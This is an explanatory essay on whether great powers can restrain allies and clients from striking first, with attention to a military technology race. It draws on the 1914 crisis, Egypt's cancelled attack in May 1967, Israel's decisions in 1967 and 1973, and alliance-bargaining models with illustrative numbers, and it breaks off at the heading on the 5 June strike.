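# Whether great powers can restrain allies and clients from pre-emptive strikes in a military technology race

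## What does it mean for a great power to hold a partner back from striking first?

On the morning of 6 October 1973, less than four hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first. She did so even though a strike "would make the situation much easier for us", according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

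Great powers have asked weaker states for promises like this one many times. Some held back, some struck anyway, and some struck on a smaller scale than planned. Why did they respond differently, and could the same pressure work in a race over military technology, especially the current race in military AI, where a state might prepare a strike without moving any aircraft?

### Patrons and partners

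A patron is a great power that protects, arms or funds a weaker state, its partner, and tries to influence what that state does. A partner with a defence treaty is an ally, and one that depends on the patron without a treaty is a client. South Korea has been an American ally since 1953, while Israel was an American client in 1973. Many writers use these words loosely. Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, calls the Arab states and Israel both "clients" and "allies" of the superpowers in one sentence.

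Restraint is a patron's effort to stop, delay or shrink a partner's use of force, whether or not the effort succeeds. Henry Kissinger (1973) wrote in *Report to the President* that he had told the Soviet ambassador that both superpowers had "a special responsibility to restrain their respective friends". The opposite is a green light, a patron's explicit or tacit consent to a partner's strike. The same patron can do both within weeks. Burr writes that later in October 1973 Kissinger gave a "virtual green light" to Israeli violations of a UN ceasefire.

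### Pre-emption, prevention and retaliation

A state strikes pre-emptively because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 is the usual example. A state strikes preventively to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though no attack is imminent, as when Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Retaliation comes after the enemy has attacked, as when American bombers hit Tokyo in April 1942, four months after Pearl Harbor.

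The US Defense Department sets a high bar for calling an attack pre-emptive. Its definition, quoted in Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". In a crisis governments act on less than that, and they can be wrong. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, instead classifies attacks by what the attacker hopes to gain. Both sides gain by going first in a pre-emptive crisis, whereas in a preventive one only the declining side wants war now and the rising side would much rather wait. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop the attack, because better warning of enemy moves makes pre-emption less urgent but does nothing about a rival who will be stronger in five years.

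Governments have a legal reason to call preventive strikes pre-emptive, and they often do. The Caroline standards, the traditional legal test for striking first, require that the threat be imminent, the strike necessary and the damage proportionate. A preventive strike fails this test because the threat is not imminent. The Bush administration's security strategy of September 2002 stretched the word "pre-emptive" to cover threats that had not yet taken shape, and the invasion of Iraq followed six months later. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone describes preventive war as "simply about fear of the future" and classes Iraq, the Iranian nuclear programme and North Korea as preventive cases.

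### How two peaceful states could end up at war

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He starts from a first-move advantage, which is how much better a state expects to do by striking first than by being struck first.

Suppose striking first brings a large advantage. State A does not want to attack but suspects that B might. B does not want to attack either, but it can see that A is nervous and might strike first to gain the advantage. B therefore has a reason to strike before A does. A can follow this reasoning too, so it has better grounds for fearing B than it had at the start. Van Evera quotes Schelling's summary: "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

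Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect. In an invented example, each side begins by putting the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and every ten points of fear on one side add six points on the other. Each side's estimate rises to 16 per cent, then 19.6, and levels off at 25. If every ten points added eight, it would level off at 50, and if they added ten, it would never level off. How much each round adds depends on how well a side can expect to do by striking first.

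Each side's beliefs about the other drive the spiral, so a third party that both sides trust may be able to interrupt it. This is one of the few useful things a patron can do without threatening anybody. *Arab-Israel Tensions*, written by William Quandt on the morning of 6 October 1973, records that Meir asked Washington to tell the Egyptians and the Soviets that Israel had no plan to attack. Kissinger passed the assurance on, but it did not prevent the war because Egypt and Syria had their own reasons for fighting.

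Schelling's logic is hard to fault, but when Van Evera looked for real cases, he found only one weak instance. In 1967, two Israeli officials remarked that Egypt might attack because it expected an Israeli attack. Van Evera thought even those remarks were debating points, and he noted that the theory was by then well enough known to have given the officials the idea. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, he explains that governments underestimate how threatening they look, so they seldom consider that a rival might strike out of fear. Governments more often fear an enemy's attack without supposing that the enemy fears theirs.

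### What mobilisation does

Mobilisation is the visible readying of forces for war, such as calling up reserves or moving aircraft. It alarms the enemy, who may read it as the start of an attack or decide to strike before the other side is ready. But it also takes time and is hard to hide, which gives outsiders a chance to step in. Mobilisation has provided much of a patron's warning time, which is the interval between the patron's learning of a planned strike and the last moment anyone can call it off.

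Both effects were at work in July 1914, and Germany chose not to restrain its much weaker ally, Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of the heir to its throne and wanted to crush it, while Russia backed Serbia. Early in July Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided, the so-called blank cheque, and pressed it to act quickly. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. In Van Evera's account, Russia ordered the first steps of mobilisation on 25 July, less than two hours before the ultimatum ran out. It ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, partly because its foreign minister feared that Germany would otherwise complete its own preparations in secret. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

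That left nine days for diplomacy, and diplomats made some use of them. By 29 July the British government and the German emperor both favoured a plan for Austria-Hungary to halt in Belgrade, and Germany had belatedly begun trying to restrain its ally. Russia's general mobilisation cut this short. Secrecy did as much damage as haste. Germany's war plan opened with a surprise attack on the Belgian fortresses at Liège as soon as mobilisation began, so for Germany mobilising meant war. The army had not told Germany's civilian leaders about the attack, and the British government did not know about it either. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did little to restrain Russia, partly because he took mobilisation to be "preparation, but not war".

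Van Evera thinks the 1914 crisis would probably have ended peacefully with a few more days, though he says this is speculation. Historians who believe that Berlin wanted a war, or was at least content to risk one, would answer that more time would not have helped.

### How rare is pre-emptive war?

Pre-emptive wars are rarer than the fame of 1914 suggests. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars since 1815 and classed only three, under 5 per cent, as pre-emptive: the First World War, the war between the United States and China in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He added that even in those three, the pre-emptive motive alone was not enough to cause the war.

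Van Evera, who reports the count, disputes Reiter's conclusion. He replies that few wars have a single cause, and that three major wars in 180 years is more than "almost never". His own list leaves out Korea, where he thinks China saw an opportunity more than a threat, and adds Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940 and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Lindley's figure is far larger, 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, but it covers both pre-emptive and preventive wars. The databases he used do not record how imminent a threat was, so he mainly counted wars in which a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. If Reiter is roughly right, most of the wars Lindley counted must have been preventive. Lindley also found that the states that started them had less than half the power of the states they attacked, and states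 so much weaker than their opponents tend to need a patron.

So a patron will more often deal with a partner that fears for its security over the next decade than with one that expects an attack that day, and it has some reason to be sceptical when a partner says that an attack is imminent. But the low count is not evidence that restraint is unnecessary, because a list of wars omits strikes that governments considered and then dropped, including any that a patron prevented. Lindley's list also omits small raids such as the one on Osirak, because it includes only wars with more than a thousand battle casualties.

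A first-move advantage can do harm even when nobody pre-empts. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this in terms of bargaining, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Two evenly matched states are dividing a territory, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its value in a war. Each can expect half the territory from fighting, minus that loss, or 40 per cent, so both prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40 to war. If the side that strikes first wins 55 per cent of the time, each can expect 45 per cent from attacking, and the acceptable splits shrink to those between 45:55 and 55:45. At 60 per cent, only an even split is acceptable to both, and above that no split is. Pre-emptive wars are rare because advantages that large are rare. Smaller advantages still reduce the range of acceptable deals, which makes a war with some other main cause more likely.

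They also encourage secrecy, which Van Evera considers their worst effect. A state that needs surprise cannot say plainly what would make it fight, and it may also have to hide its plans from its own patron. In 1956 Israel, France and Britain hid their plan to attack Egypt from Washington, so they did not learn how strongly Washington would object until the war had started.

### What a technology race adds

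A race in military technology gives states motives to strike preventively. The first is a closing window. A state that is ahead, or that can still destroy what its rival is building, may expect to lose that chance once the rival catches up or moves the work out of reach. Van Evera argues that such a state can come to prefer war now to war later. It also rushes its diplomacy and distrusts agreements, since the rival could break them once it was stronger. A patron can pass on assurances and delay a strike by a few days, but neither removes the partner's fear of losing its chance. To do that, the patron has to change what the partner expects of the future by supplying weapons, offering guarantees or acting against the rival's programme itself.

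The second motive is uncertainty about what the rival has. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, describes the Manhattan Project as a race against "supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany". The German programme never came near a bomb. A patron with good intelligence might calm a partner that fears the worst, if the intelligence shows that the rival is less advanced than feared and the partner believes it. A closing window also does not always lead to an attack. The same paper notes that the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without attacking the Soviet Union, and gives a strong moral aversion to starting wars as the most likely reason.

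New weapons may also change the first-move advantage. For Van Evera, the advantage is real only if the attacker can achieve surprise, surprise shifts the balance of forces, the shift is big enough to matter, and the political damage from striking first does not cancel the gain. A first strike that turns a 1:2 disadvantage into 2:1 superiority helps a great deal if conquest takes less than 2:1, but very little if it takes 3:1. He finds that real first-move advantages are rare and imagined ones are common. Military AI could affect the odds of surprise. The term here means AI used for intelligence, targeting, planning, cyber operations or weapons that choose or reach targets with little human input. A patron has most influence over the political damage, which was the concern that weighed with Meir in 1973.

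### What each side fears

Patrons usually restrain partners because they fear entrapment, which is being drawn into a war by a partner's choices. Partners tend to listen because they fear abandonment, which is when a patron refuses to support them when they need it. Moral hazard occurs when a partner takes more risks because it expects its patron to bear some of the consequences. Austria-Hungary, for example, would hardly have risked war with Russia in 1914 without Germany's promise of support.

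## When should a partner obey, and do states with powerful allies hold back more often?

A patron that fears entrapment could promise less, but its partner may then fear abandonment and look for protection elsewhere. The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, treated these fears as a single problem, the alliance security dilemma. If the patron promises more, the reassured partner may become more aggressive.

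The patron also has to think about the enemy. In Snyder's comparison of restraint with deterrence, a state deters an enemy by threatening to use force and restrains an ally by threatening not to use force on the ally's behalf. A vague commitment gives the patron more bargaining power over its ally, because the ally cannot be sure of help, but a firm and explicit one does more to deter the enemy. A patron that wants both must restrain the ally without alienating it and deter the enemy without provoking it. It could tell the ally one thing and the enemy another, but diplomatic messages leak.

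In Snyder's account, Edward Grey could see before 1914 that the tightening bond between Britain, France and Russia was alarming Germany, but he feared losing France and Russia if he tried to conciliate Germany. Luigi Albertini thought a clear British stand in July 1914, for or against fighting, would have prevented the war. Snyder cites A. J. P. Taylor for the opposite view.

Bargaining power within an alliance depends on who needs whom more. Before 1914 France extracted a firmer commitment from Britain, which needed France more than France needed it, but had to give a firmer one to Russia, which needed France less. Snyder pointed out that a superpower's leverage is limited even over partners that need it more. The United States did not need Western Europe's armies to defend its own territory, but it had a strong interest in keeping Soviet power out of Western Europe, so an American threat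 to leave was hard to believe. Snyder thought the weakness of the alliance security dilemma was a major reason why NATO's members kept quarrelling.

### Why strong patrons often fail

Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) examines six American attempts to restrain Israel. Three succeeded, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. The United States failed to stop Israel's nuclear programme under President Kennedy, its attack in June 1967 and its invasion of Lebanon in 1982. The United States was far stronger than Israel every time, so its strength alone cannot explain the difference. Other scholars' argument that shared norms and institutions let weak allies constrain strong ones does not explain why Israel gave way half the time.

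Pressman argues that a patron has to use its power to make a partner obey, and that many only try persuasion. In his words, "The 800-pound gorilla has to throw its weight around". He found that patrons used their power when several conditions held.

To restrain a partner, the patron's leaders have to agree among themselves. If a president opposes a strike and the defence secretary hints that it would be welcome, the partner can listen to whichever it prefers. The patron also has to know what the partner is planning, so a partner can escape restraint through deception, as happened over Suez in 1956. And restraint has to serve the patron's most important security aims, as it did in 1991, when Israeli retaliation against Iraq might have broken up the US-led coalition. A patron with more pressing worries elsewhere will do little beyond complaining. The patron may also need to offer what Pressman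 calls a policy substitute, another way of dealing with whatever the partner wanted to attack.

Pressman counts an attempt as a success if the partner drops its plan, accepts a substitute or merely modifies the plan. By that standard, a patron that persuades its partner to bomb one site instead of ten has succeeded, even though the enemy may regard the two attacks as much the same. He also distinguishes restraint from deterrence, because a patron may threaten to cut off aid but almost never threatens to attack its own ally.

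Pressman drew his conditions from about ten American and British cases and used the same cases as evidence for them, a common weakness in work of this kind. It is also easy to decide afterwards that a patron that used its power must have thought its highest interests were at stake. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings?* (2002), explained success by a combination of capabilities, interests and communication, and rejected an explanation based on power. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a capability has no effect until a government has an interest in using it and tells its ally so.

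Partners cannot easily predict when a patron will think a crisis important enough to restrain an ally. In *Friends Against Friends*, James Kwoun (2025) argues, mainly from Suez in 1956 and Iraq in 2002–03, that states sometimes restrain close allies in public even when the adversary is weak and the danger of a wider war is small. They do so, he argues, when the crisis bears on a separate disagreement between the allies, usually because of the precedent it would set. If he is right, a partner cannot judge its patron's resolve from the size of the immediate danger. Patrons may also object to a war because it would waste an ally's strength. The United States and Britain had recruited Pakistan as an ally against the communist states, and they did not want it to use its strength against India.

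### What a patron can threaten or offer

Pressman's conditions concern whether a patron will act. What it can do falls under five headings.

| Tool | What it changes for the partner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened abandonment | Striking first will cost it aid, arms or protection | The partner may not believe the threat if the patron needs the partner too |
| Promised protection | An enemy attack becomes less likely or easier to survive | The partner may take more risks because of the promise |
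| Compensation | Waiting brings money, weapons or diplomatic support | It gives partners a reason to threaten strikes |
| Denial of technical means | The strike becomes harder or less likely to work | It fails if the partner can manage alone |
| An alternative way to meet the danger | The patron deals with the threat itself, or finds a way to contain it | The patron has to deliver, and may take on the risk it wanted to avoid |

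Patrons also have milder options. In *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, Won-June Hwang (2025) lists mediation, public criticism and limited sanctions, and suggests that a patron that values the alliance highly may go no further. Patrons reserve threats of abandonment for cases where the stakes are high.

Arming a partner so that it can safely wait may undercut another tool of restraint, the threat to withdraw protection. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* makes an argument about defence spending that applies here too. A patron can attach conditions to its protection only if it can credibly threaten to withdraw it, and an ally that does more for its own defence depends on that protection less. So weapons that make it safe for a partner to wait now reduce the patron's leverage later. The type of weapon also matters, because an air-defence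 battery mostly helps a partner that is under attack, whereas a long-range bomber also helps one that wants to attack first.

### How much disobedience has to cost

Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, turned the partner's choice into a formal model with three players. A challenger makes a demand, a target concedes or resists, and the target's ally may recommend a settlement. The target will concede a share x of whatever is in dispute if

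x ≤ (1 − p) + (c + k)/v

where v is the value of the disputed thing to the target, p is the target's chance of winning a war over it, c is what the war would cost the target, and k is what the target would lose by ignoring its ally's advice.

The condition comes from comparing what the target gets by conceding with what it gets by fighting. If it concedes a share x of territory worth v, it keeps (1 − x)v. If it fights, it can expect pv − c − k, where p is its chance of winning, c is the damage it suffers in the war, and k is what it loses by defying its ally. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the target has an even chance of winning, and the war would do it damage worth 10. With no ally to please, the target would give up to 60 to avoid fighting. If it would lose another 15 by defying its ally, it would give up to 75.

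An ally's advice therefore strongly influences the target only if the target values the alliance. The formula also implies that a challenger has reason to demand more if it knows the ally is pressing for a settlement. But the alliance may deter the challenger from making any demands. Fang and colleagues argue that allies can both deter challengers and restrain partners.

Fang and colleagues consider a target state that faces a demand and can satisfy it by giving something up. A partner thinking of striking first must instead choose between attacking and waiting, and waiting may end in an enemy attack. Their reasoning can still be adapted to this choice. The version below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from their work.

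In a hypothetical case, a partner has 100 at stake, and a war would cost it 20 whoever starts it. Its chance of winning is 0.9 if it strikes first and 0.6 if the enemy does. It believes the enemy will attack with probability 0.8 if it waits. Striking is worth 90 − 20 = 70, minus the penalty k that the patron would impose. If the partner waits, it can expect 60 − 20 = 40 if the enemy attacks and keeps the full 100 if the enemy does not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52. The patron has to make k at least 18 for obeying to be worth as much as striking.

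A patron can reduce the necessary penalty without threatening anything. If it promises to resupply the partner in any war the enemy starts, and this raises the partner's chance of winning such a war from 0.6 to 0.8, waiting is worth 68 and a penalty of 2 is enough. If the patron instead withholds equipment the strike needs, lowering the chance of winning by striking first from 0.9 to 0.8, the necessary penalty falls from 18 to 8. Convincing the partner that the chance of an enemy attack is only 0.5 would remove the need for a penalty, since waiting would then be worth 70, the same as striking. But the partner has its own intelligence services and will not readily take a foreign government's word on whether an enemy is about to attack.

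A penalty also works only if the partner expects to face it. Nobody can hide a large air raid, but a partner might hope to hide its role in sabotage. If it thinks the patron will find out only 30 per cent of the time, the penalty it expects is 0.3k, and k has to reach 60 to cancel a gain of 18. Few patrons would punish a partner that harshly. With the promise of resupply, the gain from striking is only 2, and a penalty of about 7 would be enough at the same rate of detection.

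The example assumes that the partner's fear is accurate and sincere, which a patron should not do. A frightened government may overestimate the chance of attack, and a government that hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate it. Not every government would weigh its survival against a loss of aid as if both were sums of money. The numbers also describe a pre-emptive choice. To restrain a partner considering a preventive strike, a patron would have to keep its promise of resupply believable for years.

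### Do states with powerful allies hold back?

If powerful patrons can impose serious consequences for disobedience, their partners should use force less often than other states. Fang and colleagues tested their model on militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and the results supported it. Hwang objects that many such disputes never become crises, so the other side may have had nothing serious to respond to. Hwang also objects that the test did not show how much a powerful ally adds to the effect of having any ally at all.

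Hwang's study uses the International Crisis Behavior data, which record how individual governments responded to each crisis. A state is in crisis when it faces a threat to its basic values, little time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Each of the study's 792 observations, from 1918 to 2016, is one state in one crisis. In 200 of these, the state was not a major power but had a defence pact with one. Hwang asks whether the state's main response was military, which includes threatening or displaying force as well as using it. The analysis controls for the balance of power, whether both sides were democracies, whether they were neighbours, whether the state had economic or political trouble at home, and whether a military act had set off the crisis.

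Hwang estimates the probability of a military response with two models. The simple model uses only the crises. The two-stage model first estimates how likely a crisis was, using 169,916 observations that each cover one state's relation to another in one year. It then estimates the probability of a military response in the 651 observations that had a crisis.

| Type of state | Military response, simple model | Military response, two-stage model |
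|---|---|---|
| No defence pact | 60.8% | 56.1% |
| Defence pact, but not with a major power | 53.5% | 50.1% |
| Defence pact with a major power | 46.4% | 39.8% |

For every 100 crises, the simple model predicts about 61 military responses from states without a pact and about 46 from states with a major-power ally. The difference is real but modest. Almost half of the states with a powerful ally still threatened or used force. How the crisis began mattered more than a state's alliances, as the estimated effect of a military trigger was about twice that of a defence pact.

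The evidence that powerful allies matter more than other allies is mixed. In Hwang's simple model, having a major-power ally has a statistically significant effect only when the model leaves out defence pacts in general. In the two-stage model the effect is significant, though only at the 10 per cent level when Hwang compares states that all have defence pacts. But in the first stage of that model, neighbouring states appear much less likely to have crises than distant ones, which is the opposite of what Hwang expects. This is a reason for some caution, although the other estimates would be unaffected if the neighbour variable is merely coded backwards.

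Hwang then splits the two-stage results by period and finds a significant effect only during the Cold War, from 1946 to 1990. Hwang's explanation is that partners had to comply because they could not easily switch patrons when there were only two superpowers. Snyder's argument about NATO suggests the opposite, that allies could ignore the United States if it needed them too much to risk losing them. Both may be right about different partners, since the United States had more reason to worry about losing West Germany than about losing a small state far from the main front.

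The data are too sparse to establish Hwang's conclusion that major powers have less leverage today. The estimate for 1991 to 2011 rests on 63 observations and is so imprecise that the effect could be as large as it was during the Cold War. The estimate for 1918 to 1945 has the same problem, with only 88 observations.

Hwang counts only allies with a written defence pact, and so classes a client such as Israel in 1973 as a state with no major-power ally. Some of the best-known attempts at restraint are therefore wrongly counted as cases without such an ally.

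Other researchers have studied allies as mediators. Owsiak and Frazier (2014), in *The Conflict Management Efforts of Allies in Interstate Disputes*, examined militarised disputes between 1946 and 2000 and found that allies were more likely than non-allies to step in to manage a partner's dispute. They argue that the depth of the alliance also matters. This is evidence that allies try to manage disputes, but not that they succeed. Christopher Gelpi's 1999 chapter, *Alliances as Instruments of Intra-Allied Control*, also studies allies as mediators. A mediator with ties to one side can withhold something from that side, which a neutral mediator usually cannot do.

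None of these studies has direct evidence of a patron telling a partner not to attack. Hwang observes that a state had a powerful ally and did not respond with force, which could have happened without any pressure from the ally. The patron's own forces may have deterred the adversary, so that the partner had no need to act. Patrons may also choose partners that are already cautious. According to Pressman, however, the United States signed its treaties with South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954 largely to control governments that it thought might start a war. If patrons often ally with the most belligerent states for that reason, a simple comparison of states with and without powerful allies will understate how much patrons restrain their partners.

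### Does protection make partners reckless?

The argument against expecting restraint from alliances is moral hazard. Snyder and others have warned that protection emboldens partners to bargain harder or provoke their neighbours. In a 2009 formal model, Amy Yuen found that the prospect of outside help makes states more aggressive in a crisis, although a partner that would find war very damaging may still make small concessions to avoid it.

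Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, accept that protection makes partners more willing to fight but argue that this willingness can prevent wars. In their model, an ally has promised a target a certain amount of aid if war comes. A challenger decides whether to threaten the target without knowing exactly how costly the target would find a war. If threatened, the target gives in or fights.

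In a hypothetical example, a challenger demands half of a territory worth 100 and would have a 0.4 probability of winning a war for all of it. The target would lose 50 by giving in and an expected 40 of the territory's value by fighting, so it will fight only if its other losses from war are below 10. The challenger believes those losses are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, so it puts the chance of resistance at 20 per cent. If an ally promises aid worth 20, the target will fight as long as its other losses are below 30, and the chance of resistance rises to 60 per cent.

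With the same amount of moral hazard, an ally's promise of aid can remove the risk of war or raise it, depending on how much the challenger would lose by fighting. If the challenger would lose 90 in a war, the promise reduces the value of making a threat from 30 to −10, so the challenger leaves the target alone. If it would lose only 60, the threat is still worth 8 after the promise, so the challenger goes ahead, and the risk of war is three times what it was without the promise.

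Benson and colleagues use this to answer a criticism that the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus had made of earlier work. Enemies sometimes back down when they see that their target has help, and scholars who blamed wars on emboldened partners had often failed to explain why this did not happen.

But the partner in this model can only respond to a threat, so the model cannot show whether protection encourages pre-emptive strikes. The earlier example of a partner deciding whether to strike or wait is more useful for that. Suppose the patron promises to cover half of the partner's war costs, whoever starts the fighting. Striking is then worth 80 and waiting 60, so the penalty needed to hold the partner back rises from 18 to 20. If the patron promises to cover the same share only when the enemy strikes first, striking stays at 70 while waiting is still worth 60, and the penalty falls to 10.

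Treaties have long contained conditions of this kind. Benson and colleagues describe one from 1656, in which France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery if an enemy attacked it, and Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses on the same terms. These conditions are hard to enforce. A patron may warn its partner not to expect help if it strikes first, but once the war has begun and the partner is losing, the patron still has the interests that led it to protect the partner. A partner that expects this will discount the warning. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour found another possible solution in their models, in which an ally leaves its partner unsure of getting help. This is Snyder's vague commitment, and it has the same drawback, because it leaves the enemy unsure too.

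Statistical evidence for moral hazard is no more decisive than the evidence for restraint. Hwang's review of earlier research cites a 1966 study by David Singer and Melvin Small, which found that many wars followed the formation of alliances. But states that expect a war look for allies, so this sequence is weak evidence that alliances cause wars. The review also cites more recent work by Ryou-Ellison and Gold, who concluded that alliances increase low-level provocations at sea, but between the allies themselves. Hwang's own first-stage estimates show no significant link between having a defence pact and getting into a crisis from 1918 to 2011, and a weak positive link from 1918 to 1945.

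Moral hazard and restraint can exist in the same alliance. A guarantee might make a partner more willing to provoke an enemy, and the patron might then stop the partner from going to war once a crisis has started. In a study of crises, the patron would look like a peacemaker, even though the crisis might not have happened without its guarantee.

### The strikes that left no record

Like lists of wars, databases of crises and disputes omit any strike that a patron prevented in private. Suppose patrons learn of 100 planned strikes. They prevent 60 in private and stop 10 of the 40 that become open crises. Their success rate is 70%, but a study of the crises would find a rate of 25%.

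The crises that become visible are also likely to be the harder ones. A partner that has reached the edge of war against its patron's wishes probably has strong reasons to fight or little fear of the penalty. Restraint therefore looks less effective than it is, both because some crises never become visible and because the visible ones tend to be harder.

Other errors make restraint look more effective than it is. A government may talk about a strike it doesn't intend to carry out in order to get weapons or attention, and its patron then gets credit for preventing an attack that nobody had planned. A partner that ignores its patron and secretly sabotages an enemy laboratory may leave nothing that a database would count as a dispute, so the patron's failure goes unrecorded.

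Hwang's two-stage model partly addresses this problem by estimating which pairs of states were likely to have a crisis. It cannot estimate how often patrons tried to restrain their partners, because the data do not record those attempts. Hwang also acknowledges that a count of military responses leaves out other things allies try to restrain, such as provocations before a crisis and the development of nuclear weapons.

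Government archives can fill some of the gap. Cabinet minutes and ambassadors' telegrams may show whether a partner had a strike ready, what its patron threatened or offered, and what ministers said before they decided. These records need careful reading, because a government that held back for its own military reasons may tell its patron that it did so as a favour and ask for something in return.

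## Why did Egypt hold back in May 1967, Israel strike that June, and Israel hold back in 1973?

The records are unusually full for three Egyptian and Israeli decisions. Each time, a government had an air attack ready and its patron wanted it to wait. Egypt cancelled its attack on 27 May 1967, Israel launched one on 5 June, and on 6 October 1973 Israel let Egypt and Syria strike first.

### Egypt's cancelled attack

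The 1967 crisis began on 13 May, when the Soviet Union, Egypt's patron, gave Egypt and Syria a false warning that Israel was preparing to attack Syria. American intelligence contradicted the warning, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Historians still argue over whether Moscow lied or was mistaken, a question that the Wilson Center's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* discusses. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, put his forces on alert and asked the UN to withdraw the peacekeepers who had stood between the two armies in Sinai since 1957. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, which used it to reach Israel's southern port.

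Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded Egypt's armed forces, wanted to go further. His plan, Operation Dawn, would open with air attacks on Israel's airfields, ports, cities and nuclear research centre near Dimona. Tanks would then drive from northern Sinai across the Negev desert and cut Israel in two. Amer set the attack for 27 May.

Two days before that date, on 25 May, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, reached Washington with an Israeli assessment that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and a request for a public American statement of support. Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1967), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, reported that American intelligence did not confirm the assessment. Eban had told Rusk that he would not press the point, and had distanced himself from the wording of his own government's telegram. Yet Egypt probably did have an attack planned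 for two days later.

On 26 May American officials nevertheless asked Egypt's ambassador to make sure that his country did not fire first. In the early hours of 27 May the Soviet ambassador, Dmitri Pozhidaev, woke Nasser to pass on the same request from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Amer called off the attack. Nasser described both messages in his 9 June speech offering to resign.

Accounts differ on how much the night visit mattered. The Israeli historian and diplomat Michael Oren gives it most of the credit, because Nasser learned from the Soviets that the Americans knew of the plan. Hussein el-Shafei, one of Nasser's vice-presidents, said that Nasser cancelled the operation as soon as he found out what Amer intended. If so, the ambassador only reinforced a decision that Nasser would have made anyway. Nasser's own speech does not settle the matter, because he had just lost most of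 his air force on the ground and it suited him to say that two superpowers had talked him out of striking first. Egypt has not opened its military archives, so the story of that night rests on memoirs and interviews.

According to Egyptian accounts of a command meeting on 2 June, Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days but refused to let the air force strike first, because he thought this would bring the United States into the war. Fear of American intervention may have restrained him at least as much as Soviet pressure did.

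The Soviet message could also have worked without any threat. Amer's plan depended on surprise, and if the Americans knew about it, the Israelis probably did too. A patron can make such a strike less attractive just by telling its partner that the plan has been discovered.

Soviet leaders sent mixed signals. An Egyptian delegation under the defence minister, Shams Badran, was in Moscow from 25 to 28 May. Egyptian participants later recalled that Kosygin told them to be content with what they had already gained, while the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, saw Badran off at the airport with a hearty promise of support. Badran reported the promise to Nasser as if it were policy. Moscow stopped, or helped stop, the air attack, but it did not get the strait reopened, and its closure gave Israel its reason for war.

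### Why Israel waited for a week

President Lyndon Johnson was trying to hold Israel back during the same days, and he also had a promise from 1957 to honour. President Eisenhower had persuaded Israel to leave Sinai that year partly by assuring it that the United States would support its use of the strait.

Johnson met Eban on 26 May and told him twice, slowly, that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go it alone. He also predicted that if war came, "you will whip the hell out of them", according to the American record quoted by the History News Network. Johnson may have meant that Israel was strong enough to wait, but he was also telling Eban that Washington did not expect to have to rescue Israel if it attacked.

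Johnson offered a plan to reopen the strait in return for patience. Britain had proposed that the maritime nations declare it open to all ships and perhaps back the declaration with warships. In the American version, Red Sea Regatta, a "probing force" would sail through if Egypt still refused, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1967 Arab-Israeli War*. The plan was a policy substitute in Pressman's sense. But Johnson warned Eban that he could do nothing without Congress, and other governments were reluctant to send ships. By 31 May the United States had got no further than cabling a draft declaration to its embassies.

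The offer was still believable when the Israeli cabinet met on 28 May. Ministers split nine to nine, according to what Rusk told British officials in a conversation quoted in *The Six-Day War*. Without a majority for war, Israel waited. According to *Telegram From the United States Embassy in Israel*, Eban told the American ambassador two days later that the question had been closely balanced. He said it was decided by a message that the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, received on the morning of the meeting and by Eban's own account of his talks in Washington. The ministers had agreed to let diplomacy run on the understanding that it would be backed by effective means of enforcement.

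Waiting hurt Israel's economy, though, because its army consisted mostly of reservists, who could not work while in uniform. Meir Amit, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, explained the problem to CIA director Richard Helms in Washington on 1 June. The US government declassified the record of their conversation, the National Archives' *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), only in March 2026. In it, Amit complains that nobody is in the fields and the harvest is still standing. Israel could not send its reservists home while 82,000 Egyptian troops remained in Sinai, so Nasser could ruin its economy without attacking. Amit thought Israel could wait a few more days, or a week.

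In the previous section's invented example, striking was worth 70 to the partner and waiting 52, so a penalty of 18 was enough to hold it back. If keeping the reserves in uniform lowers the value of waiting by 2 a day, that value falls to 38 after a week, and the patron then needs a penalty of 32. In 1967, delay also made striking less attractive. Amit said that the Egyptians had used the time to dig in, and that if Israel attacked now it would probably suffer twice as many casualties as it would have a week or ten days earlier. He concluded that Israel should hurry, before the likely casualties rose again.

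### The strike of 5 June

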